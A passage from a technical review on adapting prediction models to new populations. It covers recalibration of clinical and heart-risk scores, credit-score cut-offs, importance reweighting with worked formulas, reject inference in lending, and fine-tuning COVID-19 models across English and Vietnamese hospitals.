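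Ogero and colleagues conclude that the recalibrated models could still be clinically harmful, because none was perfectly calibrated. Perfect calibration is too strict a standard for RISC-Malawi, whose remaining error is small and statistically detectable largely because the test was so big. The paper's analysis of clinical usefulness gives a better reason for caution. It weighed the benefit of prioritising children who would otherwise deteriorate against the drawback of prioritising others unnecessarily. Among 1,120 children eligible for all four models, RISC-Malawi did only slightly better than the other models, or than treating all children alike, and only when the risk at which staff would act was between 20% and 40%.

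### Heart-risk scores from Framingham to Singapore

The Framingham score, developed from a study of residents of a Massachusetts town, overestimated cardiovascular risk in some European populations. According to *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations*, this was the main reason for developing a European score, SCORE, from cohorts in 12 countries. *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction Models in China, Japan, and Korea* reports that Framingham and later American scores also greatly overestimated risk in those three countries, where coronary heart disease is much rarer than in the West but stroke is more common.

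One remedy was to keep the American coefficients and substitute local averages. Scores that predict events over several years often use the formula

risk = 1 − S^h

where S is the proportion of people with average risk factors who remain free of the disease, and h is how many times the average hazard a person faces. If S is 0.95, an average person has a 5% risk and someone with twice the hazard has a risk of just under 10%. Where S is 0.98, those risks are 2% and 4%. *Comparison of validation and application on various cardiovascular disease mortality risk prediction* describes such an adjustment of Framingham for rural China, with local figures for both the average risk factors and the incidence of disease.

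The review of East Asian scores describes the results of recalibration as unsatisfactory, and China, Japan and South Korea each developed their own scores. A likely reason is that strokes make up a higher share of cardiovascular events there. High blood pressure is an especially strong cause of stroke, while cholesterol matters more for heart attacks, so the inputs need different weights, and changing the baseline does not adjust them. However, many of the national scores have not been tested externally.

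A single correction can also miss errors that cancel out. Riley and colleagues describe a test on 1.1 million British women in which Framingham predicted only 3% too many cardiovascular events overall, but overestimated risk for women aged 40 to 64 and underestimated it for those aged 70 to 74. A new intercept would shift both groups' predictions in the same direction, making one of the errors worse.

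Current European charts have regional recalibration built in. The developers of SCORE2 estimated its coefficients from 677,684 people in 13 countries, as *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms* reports. They then divided Europe into four risk regions according to national death rates from cardiovascular disease. *Risk estimation for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease* lists the data used for the recalibration, which works roughly as follows:

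1. Take cardiovascular death rates from the World Health Organization.
2. Multiply them by a factor, based on representative data from the region, to estimate the rate of all cardiovascular events, including those that people survive.
3. Put national averages for blood pressure, cholesterol and other risk factors into the model to obtain the average risk it predicts at each age.
4. Find the rescaling that brings the predicted averages into line with the estimated rates, and apply it to each person's risk.

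This method lets a country without its own long-running study use the score, but it makes a person's predicted risk depend heavily on where they live. *Beyond SCORE2*, a review focused on Romania, notes that the same age, blood pressure and other inputs give a risk 3.5 to 4 times as high in the highest-risk region as in the lowest. It also warns that risk varies within countries, which a regional average does not reflect.

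Singapore is a good place to examine this problem because its main ethnic groups have different rates of heart disease. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* (Lim, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested SCORE2 Asia-Pacific, a version of SCORE2 recalibrated for four Asia-Pacific risk regions. Even with the setting for low-risk countries, the model overestimated risk among Chinese Singaporeans. For the three-fifths of this group with the lowest predicted risks, the predictions were on average more than double the observed rates. The predictions were satisfactory for Indians, but for Malays they were too high for people at low risk and too low for those at high risk.

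Lim and colleagues also recalibrated an American score, the Pooled Cohort Equations, separately for each sex and ethnic group. They used one Singaporean cohort for the recalibration and a second for this test:

| Group | Events predicted over ten years | Events observed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese men | 163 | 125 |
| Chinese women | 75 | 50 |
| Malay men | 239 | 233 |
| Malay women | 112 | 151 |
| Indian men | 202 | 208 |
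| Indian women | 115 | 110 |
| Everyone | 906 | 880 |

The recalibrated score was better than the original and predicted only 3% too many events overall, but it predicted about 50% too many for Chinese women and 26% too few for Malay women. The second cohort was on average 13 years older and had higher rates of diabetes and high blood pressure, which may explain part of the error. Recalibrating the score on one group of Singaporeans did not fully correct it for another, even with separate figures for each sex and ethnic group.

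Correcting each group separately can also change how people from different groups rank against each other, although the order within each group stays the same. For example, a Chinese man and a Malay man with the same original risk may receive different corrected risks. Lim and colleagues stress that ethnicity stands in for social and environmental causes that the score does not measure.

### What a new cut-off can repair

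Many decisions depend only on whether a risk exceeds a cut-off, and for these, moving the cut-off can have the same effect as recalibration. After the intercept correction in Beijing, a cut-off of 10% on the corrected risk selects the same patients as a cut-off of 17.6% on the original risk. Hospitals can choose cut-offs from their own cases, as researchers did in four NHS trusts. But moving the cut-off leaves the displayed risk wrong, so recalibration is better if a patient and surgeon will use the figure to decide whether to operate.

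Neither recalibration nor a new threshold improves a model that ranks patients' risk poorly. Huang and colleagues chose the threshold that best balanced finding complications against avoiding false alarms. At that threshold, the original 2016 model identified 68% of the patients who had complications, but also flagged 31% of those who didn't. Because complications were uncommon, only 16% of flagged patients had one. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed more complications.

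Lenders face the same trade-off when a credit score is less accurate for one group. In *One Threshold Doesn’t Fit All*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) used a sample of US credit records from 2000 to 2021 to train models to predict whether a person who was not in default would fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. The models did not use location, but they predicted default less well for people in lower-income neighbourhoods, where median income was below 80% of the figure for the metropolitan area, than for everyone else.

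The researchers simulated a lender that approves everyone above a single credit score, chosen to maximise profit assuming one default cancels the gain from four repaid loans. With XGBoost, the stronger of their two models, the lender approved 85% of creditworthy people in lower-income areas and 91% elsewhere. Lowering the cut-off only in lower-income areas closed this gap without rejecting more people elsewhere.

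The lower cut-off also let in more people who would default. Approved applicants who would default rose from 2.3% to 4.1% of the lower-income group, and some of them would have been better off without the loan. Simulated profit fell by about 0.6%. Meursault and colleagues describe smaller reductions in the cut-off as a compromise that would leave part of the gap but cost the lender less.

A better model, by contrast, can make the trade-off less severe. In the simulation, XGBoost with separate cut-offs was more profitable than logistic regression with a single one, and it removed a gap of about seven percentage points. In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) found that a machine learning model was more accurate than a widely used US credit score for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor data better. A lender that only lowers its cut-off accepts more risk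 without correcting the old ranking errors. The profit figures are only a rough guide because the simulation combined records from many lenders and ignored differences in interest rates and loan sizes.

Separate cut-offs may also be illegal. US law bars lenders from favouring applicants by race and certain other traits, and neighbourhood income can correlate with race. In the journal version of their paper, Meursault and colleagues (2025) proposed testing separate cut-offs in special purpose credit programs, which the law allows for disadvantaged groups. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau restricted these programs with a rule that took effect in July. Commercial lenders may no longer use certain protected traits to define who is eligible (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). NCLC, a consumer-law organisation, thinks the rule makes such programs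 practically impossible for commercial lenders.

The same rule effectively ends liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for neutral policies that happen to harm a protected group. This removes one of the legal risks that Meursault and colleagues identified in using neighbourhood income. Whether a lender may set cut-offs by neighbourhood also depends on the Fair Housing Act and state laws.

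## Reweighting the original training data

Reweighting trains the model again, so unlike recalibration it can change how the model ranks cases. A short calculation justifies the method. Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss, a penalty for predicting f(x) when the outcome is y. Training looks for the model f with the lowest average loss. In the target population, that average is

R_target(f) = Σ q(x) P(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y)

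where the sum runs over all combinations of inputs and outcomes, and q(x) is how common an input is in the target population. Multiplying and dividing by p(x), its frequency in the source population, gives

R_target(f) = Σ p(x) P(y|x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × ℓ(f(x), y)

The expected loss on target cases equals the average loss in the source population with each case's loss multiplied by its importance weight, w(x) = q(x)/p(x). A model that minimises the weighted loss on source data therefore minimises the expected loss on target cases.

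The calculation depends on two conditions. The first line applies the source outcome rates, P(y|x), to target cases, so there must be no conditional shift. The second line divides by p(x), so every kind of case in the target population must also occur in the source population. Checking the target inputs can show that the second condition fails, but not that the first does.

### Estimating the weights and their cost

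With dozens of inputs, p(x) and q(x) are hard to estimate separately. A classifier can estimate their ratio directly by learning to tell source cases from target cases, as in Cai and colleagues' method for dividing up a loss. If c(x) is the classifier's probability that a case comes from the target population, and the classifier has learned from n_s source cases and n_t target cases, then

w(x) = (n_s/n_t) × c(x)/(1 − c(x))

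Suppose a hospital model was trained on 1,000 records, 900 from urban patients and 100 from rural ones, and the target population is half urban and half rural. The classifier is trained on these records and 1,000 target records, 500 from each group. Of the 600 rural records, 500 come from the target population, so c is 5/6 and the weight is 5. Of the 1,400 urban records, 500 come from the target population, so c is 500/1,400 and the weight is about 0.56. After weighting, the urban and rural training records each have a total weight of about 500, which matches the even split in the target population.

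The cost is that half of the training signal now comes from only 100 people. The effective sample size measures this loss of information:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to about 278 for the urban patients and 2,500 for the rural ones. The effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 2,778 = 360, so a weighted average over these records is about as precise as an ordinary average over 360. If only ten of the 1,000 records were rural, each would have a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would fall to 40. One unusual rural patient could then noticeably change the model.

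Two common remedies make the weights less extreme. Clipping puts a ceiling on them. Flattening replaces w with w^λ, where λ lies between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). In the example they have these effects:

| Method | Urban weight | Rural weight | Rural share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 | 1 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Flattening, λ = 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.24 | 25% | 800 |
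| Clipping at 2 | 0.56 | 2 | 29% | 723 |
| Full weighting | 0.56 | 5 | 50% | 360 |

Both remedies leave rural patients under-represented in exchange for a steadier model. The best compromise depends on how noisy the outcomes are and how badly the unweighted model fits the target population, and nobody knows either in advance. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose model averaging. They fit a model at each of 11 values of λ, from 0 to 1, and combine the predictions. They set each model's share with a formula that estimates error on the target population from source outcomes and target inputs.

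One test compared weighting methods on US birth certificates, predicting a baby's weight from the length of the pregnancy, the mother's health and similar information. The source population was births in 2016 and the target was births in 2024. In each of 1,000 runs, the test measured how far each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method in that run. With 50 source births, this gap averaged 0.0112 kg² without weights, 0.0142 with full weights and 0.0103 with model averaging. Clipping the largest tenth of the weights hardly improved on full weighting. With 200 source births, every method was within 0.001 kg² of the best, but full weighting was still slightly worse than no weighting.

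### When the model needs no weights

Weights matter when a model is too simple to fit everybody. Suppose blood pressure rises slowly with age until 60 and steeply afterwards, but the model is a straight line. If most of the source patients are young, the line will be too shallow for older people. Giving older patients more weight makes the line fit them better and younger patients worse, which is worthwhile if the target population is old.

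If the true relation is a straight line, young and old patches of data both provide evidence about the same line, so the model can fit one group well without fitting the other worse. Weighting therefore discards information for no benefit. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a linear model has the right form, the unweighted fit has the lowest expected target error in the family of fits they consider, however much the mix of inputs has changed.

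A model with the wrong form may still do better without weights if data are scarce. In simulations where the model left out nonlinear terms and interactions, the unweighted version did especially well when outcomes were noisy and source samples were small. Heavier weighting became more useful as the noise fell, because the model's wrong form then accounted for more of its error. Full weighting is therefore a risky default for the many clinical datasets that have few events and noisy outcomes.

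### Large neural networks

Unlike a straight line, a large neural network can fit every training case, so weights may end up making no difference. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs, with 5,000 of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the heavily weighted class dominated the predictions. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images labelled as dogs was no longer clearly related to the weights.

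The differently weighted models also largely agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of them gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks trained with the same weights but different random starting points. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first uses majority votes over nine networks, but they suggest that changing the weights affected the labels no more than changing the random starting point. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weighting also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning.

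Once a network classifies every training case correctly, it can reduce all the losses towards zero together, so giving a case five times the weight makes little difference. Earlier work proved that when classes are separable, training a simple linear network tends towards the boundary with the widest margin between them. That boundary depends on where the cases lie and not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) developed a formal account of how the effect of the weights fades in deep networks.

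These experiments weighted classes by q(y)/p(y), which suits label shift, but a new population may need weights on many kinds of input. The explanation applies to both cases because it requires only that the network can fit all its training data. A logistic regression with 20 inputs usually can't do that on thousands of patients with noisy outcomes, so the weights still affect it. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports this contrast on unbalanced data, where weights helped traditional models but made no difference to deep networks on an image task.

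Stopping training early is one way to preserve the effect of reweighting. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with ten each. Without reweighting, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits apart at step 183. With reweighting, it had learned all these distinctions about equally well by step 70.

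Their mathematical model explains the order. An unweighted network learns a distinction sooner if more examples involve it. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the network learns to separate the common classes about √R times as fast as the rare ones. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of a class's frequency cancel this advantage. In the mathematical model, the weights change how fast the network learns but not the solution it reaches.

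L2 regularisation, which penalises large coefficients in the network, also restores some of the effect of weighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, does not. Byrd and Lipton point out that the real strength of the weighting therefore depends on the size of a seemingly unrelated penalty, and that nobody can say what size gives the right result. The same problem applies to the choice of when to stop training. In practice, developers would need some target cases with outcomes to choose either, and reweighting then loses its main advantage over fine-tuning.

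A third approach is to retrain only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a prediction. This layer has far fewer coefficients, so it usually can't fit every case. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights still work there but should be larger than usual. Let r be the number of common cases for each rare one, π the rare class's share of the data, and δ the number of features divided by the number of retraining cases. The weight that equalises the error rates of the two classes is

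r + (r − 1) × δ/(2π − δ)

Suppose a developer has 200 features and 1,000 cases, 200 of them in the rare class. The usual weight on a rare case would be r = 4, but the formula gives 7. If δ reaches 2π, which here means 400 features, no weight can equalise the errors. The formula assumes idealised, bell-shaped data and a squared loss, but Stromberg and colleagues also found that the best weight was larger with fewer cases per feature when the task was to recognise straight hair in celebrity photographs.

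Weights are also hard to estimate for images or text, because the raw inputs have thousands of dimensions. Dynamic importance weighting instead compares source and target cases using the network's features or losses, and updates the weights during training. In *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) made this much faster by adjusting the weights a little at each step instead of solving for them again. The method can also handle conditional shift, because it uses a small set of target cases with known outcomes. Researchers have adapted it to language models, where it weights people's preferences between answers.

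### Weighting a liver cancer cohort towards published figures

Developers of a medical model often don't know which hospitals will use it, so they have no data from those hospitals' patients to compare with their training data. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried weighting the training data towards figures from a published meta-analysis. Their models predicted whether bowel cancer would return within five years of surgery to remove tumours that had spread to the liver.

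The data came from six hospitals in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, France and Austria. The researchers divided the patients by hospital and by whether they had chemotherapy after surgery, which gave ten cohorts of 70 to 1,058 patients. Among those who had surgery alone, 22% at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore and 62% in Graz were alive without a recurrence after five years.

These differences badly affected calibration. A model trained at Johns Hopkins was off by less than 10 percentage points on average in Rotterdam and Yokohama, where recurrence was similarly common, but by almost 35 points in Graz. Testing it only in Rotterdam and Yokohama would have made it look ready for general use.

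The weighting method works as follows:

1. Train a model on one cohort and predict each patient's risk of recurrence.
2. Sort the patients into eight bands by predicted risk, and calculate the share in each band.
3. Simulate a broader population whose risks follow a bell curve, with the mean and spread from the meta-analysis, and calculate its share in each band.
4. Give each patient the second share divided by the first as a weight, and train again.

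If 10% of the cohort but 20% of the simulated population fall in a band, each patient in that band counts twice. This method or a variant improved average calibration at the other hospitals for three of the five surgery-only training cohorts, and the basic method did so for four of the five chemotherapy cohorts. The improvement ranged from about 5% for Graz to more than 50% for Yokohama, where the chemotherapy cohort had only 70 patients and a recurrence-free survival of 10%. Weighting helped most where the unweighted model had been worst, but it hardly changed discrimination.

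The variant also adjusted for the patients' characteristics, such as the number and size of their tumours. It tended to do worse than the basic method, probably because studies report these characteristics inconsistently.

A patient's weight depends only on predicted risk, and hence only on recorded characteristics. The weights therefore change the proportions of high-risk and low-risk patients in the training data, but not how often patients with given characteristics relapse. They can still improve a model that fits some patients poorly, but they can't supply outcome rates from another hospital. Bertsimas and colleagues' view that the method works mainly by correcting for conditional shift, such as differences in care or in unrecorded tumour genetics, is therefore doubtful.

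The meta-analysis also represents ordinary practice imperfectly, because its figures come from four randomised trials of chemotherapy, and trial patients often differ from other patients. The study compared weighted models only with unweighted ones. Shifting the original model's intercept to match the recurrence rate in the meta-analysis would have been a useful comparison, because it needs less information than weighting and no retraining.

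A hospital that wants to use a published model has the simpler option of choosing one from a cohort whose five-year recurrence rate is similar to that of its own patients. Bertsimas and colleagues found that such models were better calibrated. In all five surgery-only cohorts, the model from the most similar cohort was the best or second-best calibrated. But good calibration didn't guarantee a useful model. At the Cleveland Clinic, the model from Graz gave nearly everyone a risk between 20% and 45%, and using it to choose patients for chemotherapy was hardly better than treating them all.

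### When the target population supplies only averages

A hospital or business may refuse to share individual records but agree to publish averages. Entropy balancing uses these averages to choose source weights that are as equal as possible while making the weighted source averages match those of the target population. If the hospital in the earlier example knew only that half of its target patients were rural, entropy balancing would give the same weights as before, 0.56 and 5.

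Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, propose a more cautious alternative called SAGE. It starts with a model trained on unweighted source data. From the differences between source and target averages, it estimates which change to the model's coefficients would reduce the target error, and then makes part of that change. The fraction is

γ = (1/n_s + d) / (1/n_s + d + 1/n_t)

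where n_s is the number of source records, n_t the number of target records behind the averages, and d an estimate of how strongly the populations differ. Suppose there are 1,000 source records and averages from only ten target records. If the populations are the same (d = 0), γ is about 0.01 and the model barely changes, since such averages are mostly noise. If d is 0.1, γ is about 0.5.

The averages can include outcomes, so both methods can adjust for some conditional shift. The theory behind SAGE assumes that the populations differ by many small random changes in how common each kind of case is. Under that assumption, entropy balancing is equivalent in large samples to making the whole change (γ = 1), which is too much when the averages are noisy.

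One test was to predict Americans' blood lead levels from surveys taken at least ten years apart. The source data were 1,000 individual records from one survey, and the target data were averages by race from another. The table gives the mean squared error over 15 pairs of years.

| Method | Averages from 800 people | Averages from 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| Source model, unchanged | 0.107 | 0.107 |
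| Entropy-balancing weights | 0.087 | 0.095 |
| Whole change (γ = 1) | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| SAGE | 0.074 | 0.085 |

With SAGE, even averages from ten people reduced the error by a fifth. Part of the gain may come from recalibration, because the averages included lead levels, and a new intercept could have corrected an overall rise or fall. The result is still encouraging because the differences between survey years only partly fitted the random-change assumption.

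Weighting sometimes did as well as SAGE or better. In forecasts of sales at nine shops from one shop's records, both methods improved on the unchanged model every time, and entropy balancing matched or beat SAGE at three shops. Zhang and Rothenhäusler also applied SAGE to the last layer of a neural network that predicted Medicare payments to hospitals. They trained the network on 5,000 records from California and adapted it to each of seven Midwestern states using averages from 80 records. The error fell by 26% to 39% in Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin, but hardly changed in Missouri and Indiana.

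### Lenders and the applicants they turned down

Lenders have a version of this problem within a single country. They train credit models on accepted applicants, because only these people have a repayment record, but use the models on everyone who applies. Methods for correcting this are called reject inference.

In the weighting method, which lenders call augmentation, the lender first estimates each applicant's probability of acceptance from past decisions, then gives each accepted applicant a weight of one divided by that probability. If a lender accepted 200 of the 500 applicants in a range of scores, each of the 200 gets a weight of 2.5, so that together they represent all 500. Apart from a constant factor, these are importance weights with accepted applicants as the source population and all applicants as the target.

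Both conditions for weighting are hard to meet here. The first requires accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded characteristics to repay equally often. This fails if the lender used information that the new model lacks, such as a court judgment for debt or a loan officer's impression. The second requires every kind of applicant to have had some chance of acceptance. Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, point out the paradox that augmentation is impossible if the lender always followed a fixed rule and the analyst knows it perfectly. Every accepted applicant then had a 100% chance of acceptance, so none can stand for the rejected applicants, who had none.

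Researchers can rarely check reject inference because nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2002) uses data from a British lender that accepted almost everyone for a period in 1997 and recorded whom it would normally have rejected. The paper counts a loan as bad if the lender passed it to debt recovery within 12 months.

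They trained weighted and unweighted logistic regressions with 46 variables on 5,413 applicants whom the lender would normally have accepted. For comparison, they trained another on 8,139 applicants of all kinds. They tested the models on two groups kept out of training, one of 4,069 applicants of all kinds and one of 2,755 whom the lender would normally have accepted.

| Training data | AUROC among normally accepted applicants | AUROC among all applicants |
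|---|---|---|
| Normally accepted, unweighted | 0.7932 | 0.7818 |
| Normally accepted, reweighted | 0.7875 | 0.7765 |
| All applicants | – | 0.7837 |

Weighting made the model slightly worse at ranking applicants. There was little to gain, because even training on the repayment records of all the rejected applicants would have raised the AUROC by only 0.002. Under its lenient normal rule, the lender accepted about two-thirds of applicants, and nearly 30% of those had bad loans, so the accepted group already contained plenty of risky borrowers to learn from.

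A stricter lender might have more to gain. To test this, the researchers built an artificial acceptance model from the 2,540 Scottish applicants and used it to sort the 9,668 English and Welsh applicants into five bands to simulate different cut-offs. Banasik and Crook later wrote that their experiments with this lender's data suggested that augmentation made predictions worse. They had also tried a model that estimates acceptance and repayment together, to allow for information that the lender had but the records lack. It achieved only a small part of an already modest potential gain.

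Their explanation is close to the earlier one about straight lines. If a model has the right form for all applicants, weights only concentrate the training on a few marginal cases. Weights help if the relation between applicants' characteristics and repayment bends among the riskiest people, and capturing that bend outweighs the loss of precision.

The table shows a larger error in how lenders usually test their models, which is on accepted applicants only. The unweighted model scored 0.7932 among normally accepted applicants but 0.7818 among all applicants, a difference six times as large as the gain from knowing every outcome. The usual test overstated accuracy even more, since the model classified 76% of normally accepted applicants correctly but only 71% of all applicants.

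More recent work also suggests improving how models are tested. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) tried an alternative to weighting in which a model predicts how some of the rejected applicants would have repaid, then trains on those predictions too. This did better than earlier reject inference methods on real credit data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) developed the approach further and added a statistical method for estimating how a model will perform on all applicants. It concludes that reject inference has only modest potential and that correcting the evaluation is much more promising.

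Using real outcomes for rejected applicants avoids the guesswork. Crook and Banasik describe a study of business leases that used credit bureau records to see how rejected applicants had repaid other lenders. The resulting model predicted the share of bad cases considerably more accurately than a model trained only on accepted applicants. The British lender obtained such outcomes by occasionally accepting people it expected to default and absorbing the losses.

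## Fine-tuning a clinical model for a new hospital or country

A hospital that has outcomes for some of its own patients can use them to fine-tune an imported model. Most clinical examples use neural networks, which turn inputs into a prediction through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes on the result. Developers of a new network usually start from random weights and adjust them in many small steps. Fine-tuning starts from the finished weights and repeats the same step:

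w_new = w_old − η × g

Here g is the gradient, the rate at which the average loss on local cases changes as the weight increases, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

Suppose a weight is 2 in the imported model, and 3 would fit the local cases best. If each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, the weight reaches 2.65 after ten steps and almost exactly 3 after 50. The learning rate and the number of steps therefore determine how far the model moves from the source population's pattern towards the local one.

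### The procedure, and why small samples overfit

A typical procedure has six steps:

1. Divide the local cases into training, validation and test sets, ideally by date, so that the test resembles future use.
2. Put the inputs into the same units and on the same scale as in the original training.
3. Load the imported weights and choose which layers to update.
4. Train with a small learning rate. After each pass through the training set, called an epoch, measure the loss on the validation set.
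5. Stop when the validation loss no longer falls, and keep the weights from the best epoch.
6. Choose a threshold on the validation set. Then run the model on the test set, alongside the unchanged model and one trained only on local cases.

The third and fifth steps guard against overfitting, which is when a network learns chance patterns in its training set. A network with 25 inputs, one hidden layer of 50 units and a single output has 1,351 weights. If the local training set contains 350 patients, 40 of whom have the disease, the network can easily learn a combination of blood results that happens to identify those 40. As it does, the training loss keeps falling but the validation loss starts to rise.

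Updating only the last layer leaves 51 weights to adjust, which makes overfitting less likely. This works if the hidden layer's combinations of inputs are still useful and only the importance of each combination has changed. It works less well if the inputs relate to each other differently, for example because the new hospital measures them at a later stage of the illness. In a deep network, developers can compromise by updating the last few layers.

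The validation set also has to include enough positive cases. If a model detects 85% of positive cases overall, its measured detection rate on a sample of 30 could easily fall anywhere from 72% to 98%. A threshold chosen on so few cases may be far from the right one, even if the model's weights are good.

### Four English hospital groups

Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, compared fine-tuning with simpler options at four NHS trusts, organisations that run public hospitals in England. Their neural networks identified COVID-19 in emergency patients from five vital signs and 20 blood measurements. The researchers trained a model at each trust and tested it at the other three, first unchanged, then with a new threshold, then after fine-tuning. They also tested each trust's own model and one pooled model.

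The researchers fine-tuned all the weights, because the network had only one hidden layer, and used a learning rate of 0.0001 so that local data would not overwrite everything the model had learned. They used a random half of the local training set to imitate a hospital with little data. They set every threshold aiming to detect 85% of patients with COVID-19 (a sensitivity of 85%).

In the table, the figures for imported models are averages over the three other trusts' models. A new threshold doesn't change the AUROC.

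| Trust tested | AUROC, as is | AUROC, fine-tuned | AUROC, trained locally | Sensitivity, as is | Sensitivity, new threshold | Sensitivity, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 76% | 80% | 81% |
| Portsmouth | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 | 67% | 79% | 80% |
| Birmingham | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 71% | 88% | 86% |
| Bedfordshire | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

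Fine-tuning improved the AUROC at every trust, but by only 0.007 to 0.020. The unchanged models already ranked patients well, and their main fault was a threshold that missed too many cases. In Portsmouth and Birmingham, a new threshold alone raised sensitivity by nearly as much as fine-tuning did, or by more. Choosing a new threshold requires only the model's output and some local outcomes, whereas fine-tuning requires the weights, which a supplier may not release.

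All the models had negative predictive values above 95.9%, meaning that more than 95.9% of the patients they cleared did not have COVID-19. But only 4.4% of Birmingham's test patients had COVID-19, so clearing every patient there would have given a value of 95.6%. The high values are therefore weaker evidence that every approach was clinically effective than the researchers suggest.

Locally trained models ranked patients slightly better than fine-tuned ones at the three larger trusts, but the comparison favours the local models because they had twice as much local training data. Bedfordshire had the smallest training set (705 patients, 85 with COVID-19), and there both the fine-tuned and the unchanged models ranked patients better than the local model. However, the Bedfordshire test included only 29 patients with COVID-19, and the local model's 95% interval ran from 0.826 to 0.978.

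The size of the source dataset also mattered. Models first trained in Bedfordshire did worse than average after fine-tuning elsewhere, scoring 0.852 in Birmingham, for example. A hospital that can choose between models trained elsewhere has reason to prefer one trained on a large dataset.

At every trust except Birmingham, the pooled model had a lower AUROC than the average imported model used without changes. At Birmingham, the two were similar. This is surprising, because the pooled training data included patients from the trust being tested. One possible reason is that the researchers rescaled the pooled training data as a single set but rescaled each trust's test data by that trust's own averages, so the same blood result could become a different number in training and in testing. The result is therefore weak evidence against pooling.

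Rescaling by local averages also helped the "unchanged" models somewhat. If one laboratory's sodium readings all run slightly high, rescaling removes the error. It would also remove a real difference, such as one hospital's patients being sicker than another's. The researchers used local averages because a hospital importing a model may not receive the original scaling figures.

They suggest that a hospital could start with an unchanged model, which needs no local cases, and adjust or fine-tune it as data accumulate. During a new epidemic, the hospital would then have a tool before it had seen enough patients to train anything.

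### From Oxford to Vietnam

Transferring the model to Vietnam was much harder. Yang, Dung and colleagues took a network trained on Oxford patients and fine-tuned it separately at the two infectious-disease hospitals described earlier. At each hospital they used the earliest 20% of patients for training (364 in Ho Chi Minh City and 322 in Hanoi) and the next 20% to set the threshold. They tested each fine-tuned model on the remaining 60% and on all patients at the other hospital. They also trained networks from scratch on the same local patients, which makes this comparison fairer than the one in England.

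| Model | AUROC in Ho Chi Minh City | AUROC in Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford model, as is | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| Fine-tuned in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.707 | 0.653 |
| Trained from scratch in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.664 | 0.639 |
| Fine-tuned in Hanoi | 0.656 | 0.650 |
| Trained from scratch in Hanoi | 0.608 | 0.662 |

Fine-tuning was better than starting from scratch in three of the four comparisons. The clearest case is the model adapted and tested in Ho Chi Minh City, where the difference of 0.043 was statistically significant (p = 0.01). In Hanoi, the model trained from scratch outperformed the fine-tuned one by 0.012, which could easily be due to chance.

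The scores in the first row come from all patients, while some of the others come only from later patients. This difference does not exaggerate the benefit of fine-tuning, because the unchanged model scored slightly lower on the later 60% alone (0.562 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.489 in Hanoi) than in the table.

A model fine-tuned in Ho Chi Minh City did as well in Hanoi as one fine-tuned in Hanoi, so most of what it learned was not specific to one hospital. This is probably because the task had changed between England and Vietnam. In England, the model had to distinguish COVID-19 from every other reason people come to an emergency department, such as a broken leg. In the Vietnamese intensive care units, it often had to distinguish COVID-19 from other serious infections, such as bacterial pneumonia, so signs of infection were much less helpful. The model could learn this harder distinction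 from patients at either Vietnamese hospital.

### Prevalence, false alarms and missing tests

The much higher frequency of COVID-19 in Vietnam can't by itself explain the low AUROC, but it greatly changes what a result means. In Ho Chi Minh City, the unchanged model detected 91% of patients with COVID-19 but also flagged 86% of those without it, a specificity of only 14%. About two-thirds of the patients it classified as negative had the disease. With the same error rates in a hospital where 5% of patients had COVID-19, only about 3% of those classified as negative would have it.

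A positive result was just as uninformative. It raised the chance that a patient in Ho Chi Minh City had COVID-19 from 75% to about 76%.

After fine-tuning, the models still wrongly flagged between 58% and 67% of patients without COVID-19 across the two hospitals. They ranked patients better than the original model did, but with an AUROC of about 0.7, no threshold could both detect most cases and clear most patients without the disease.

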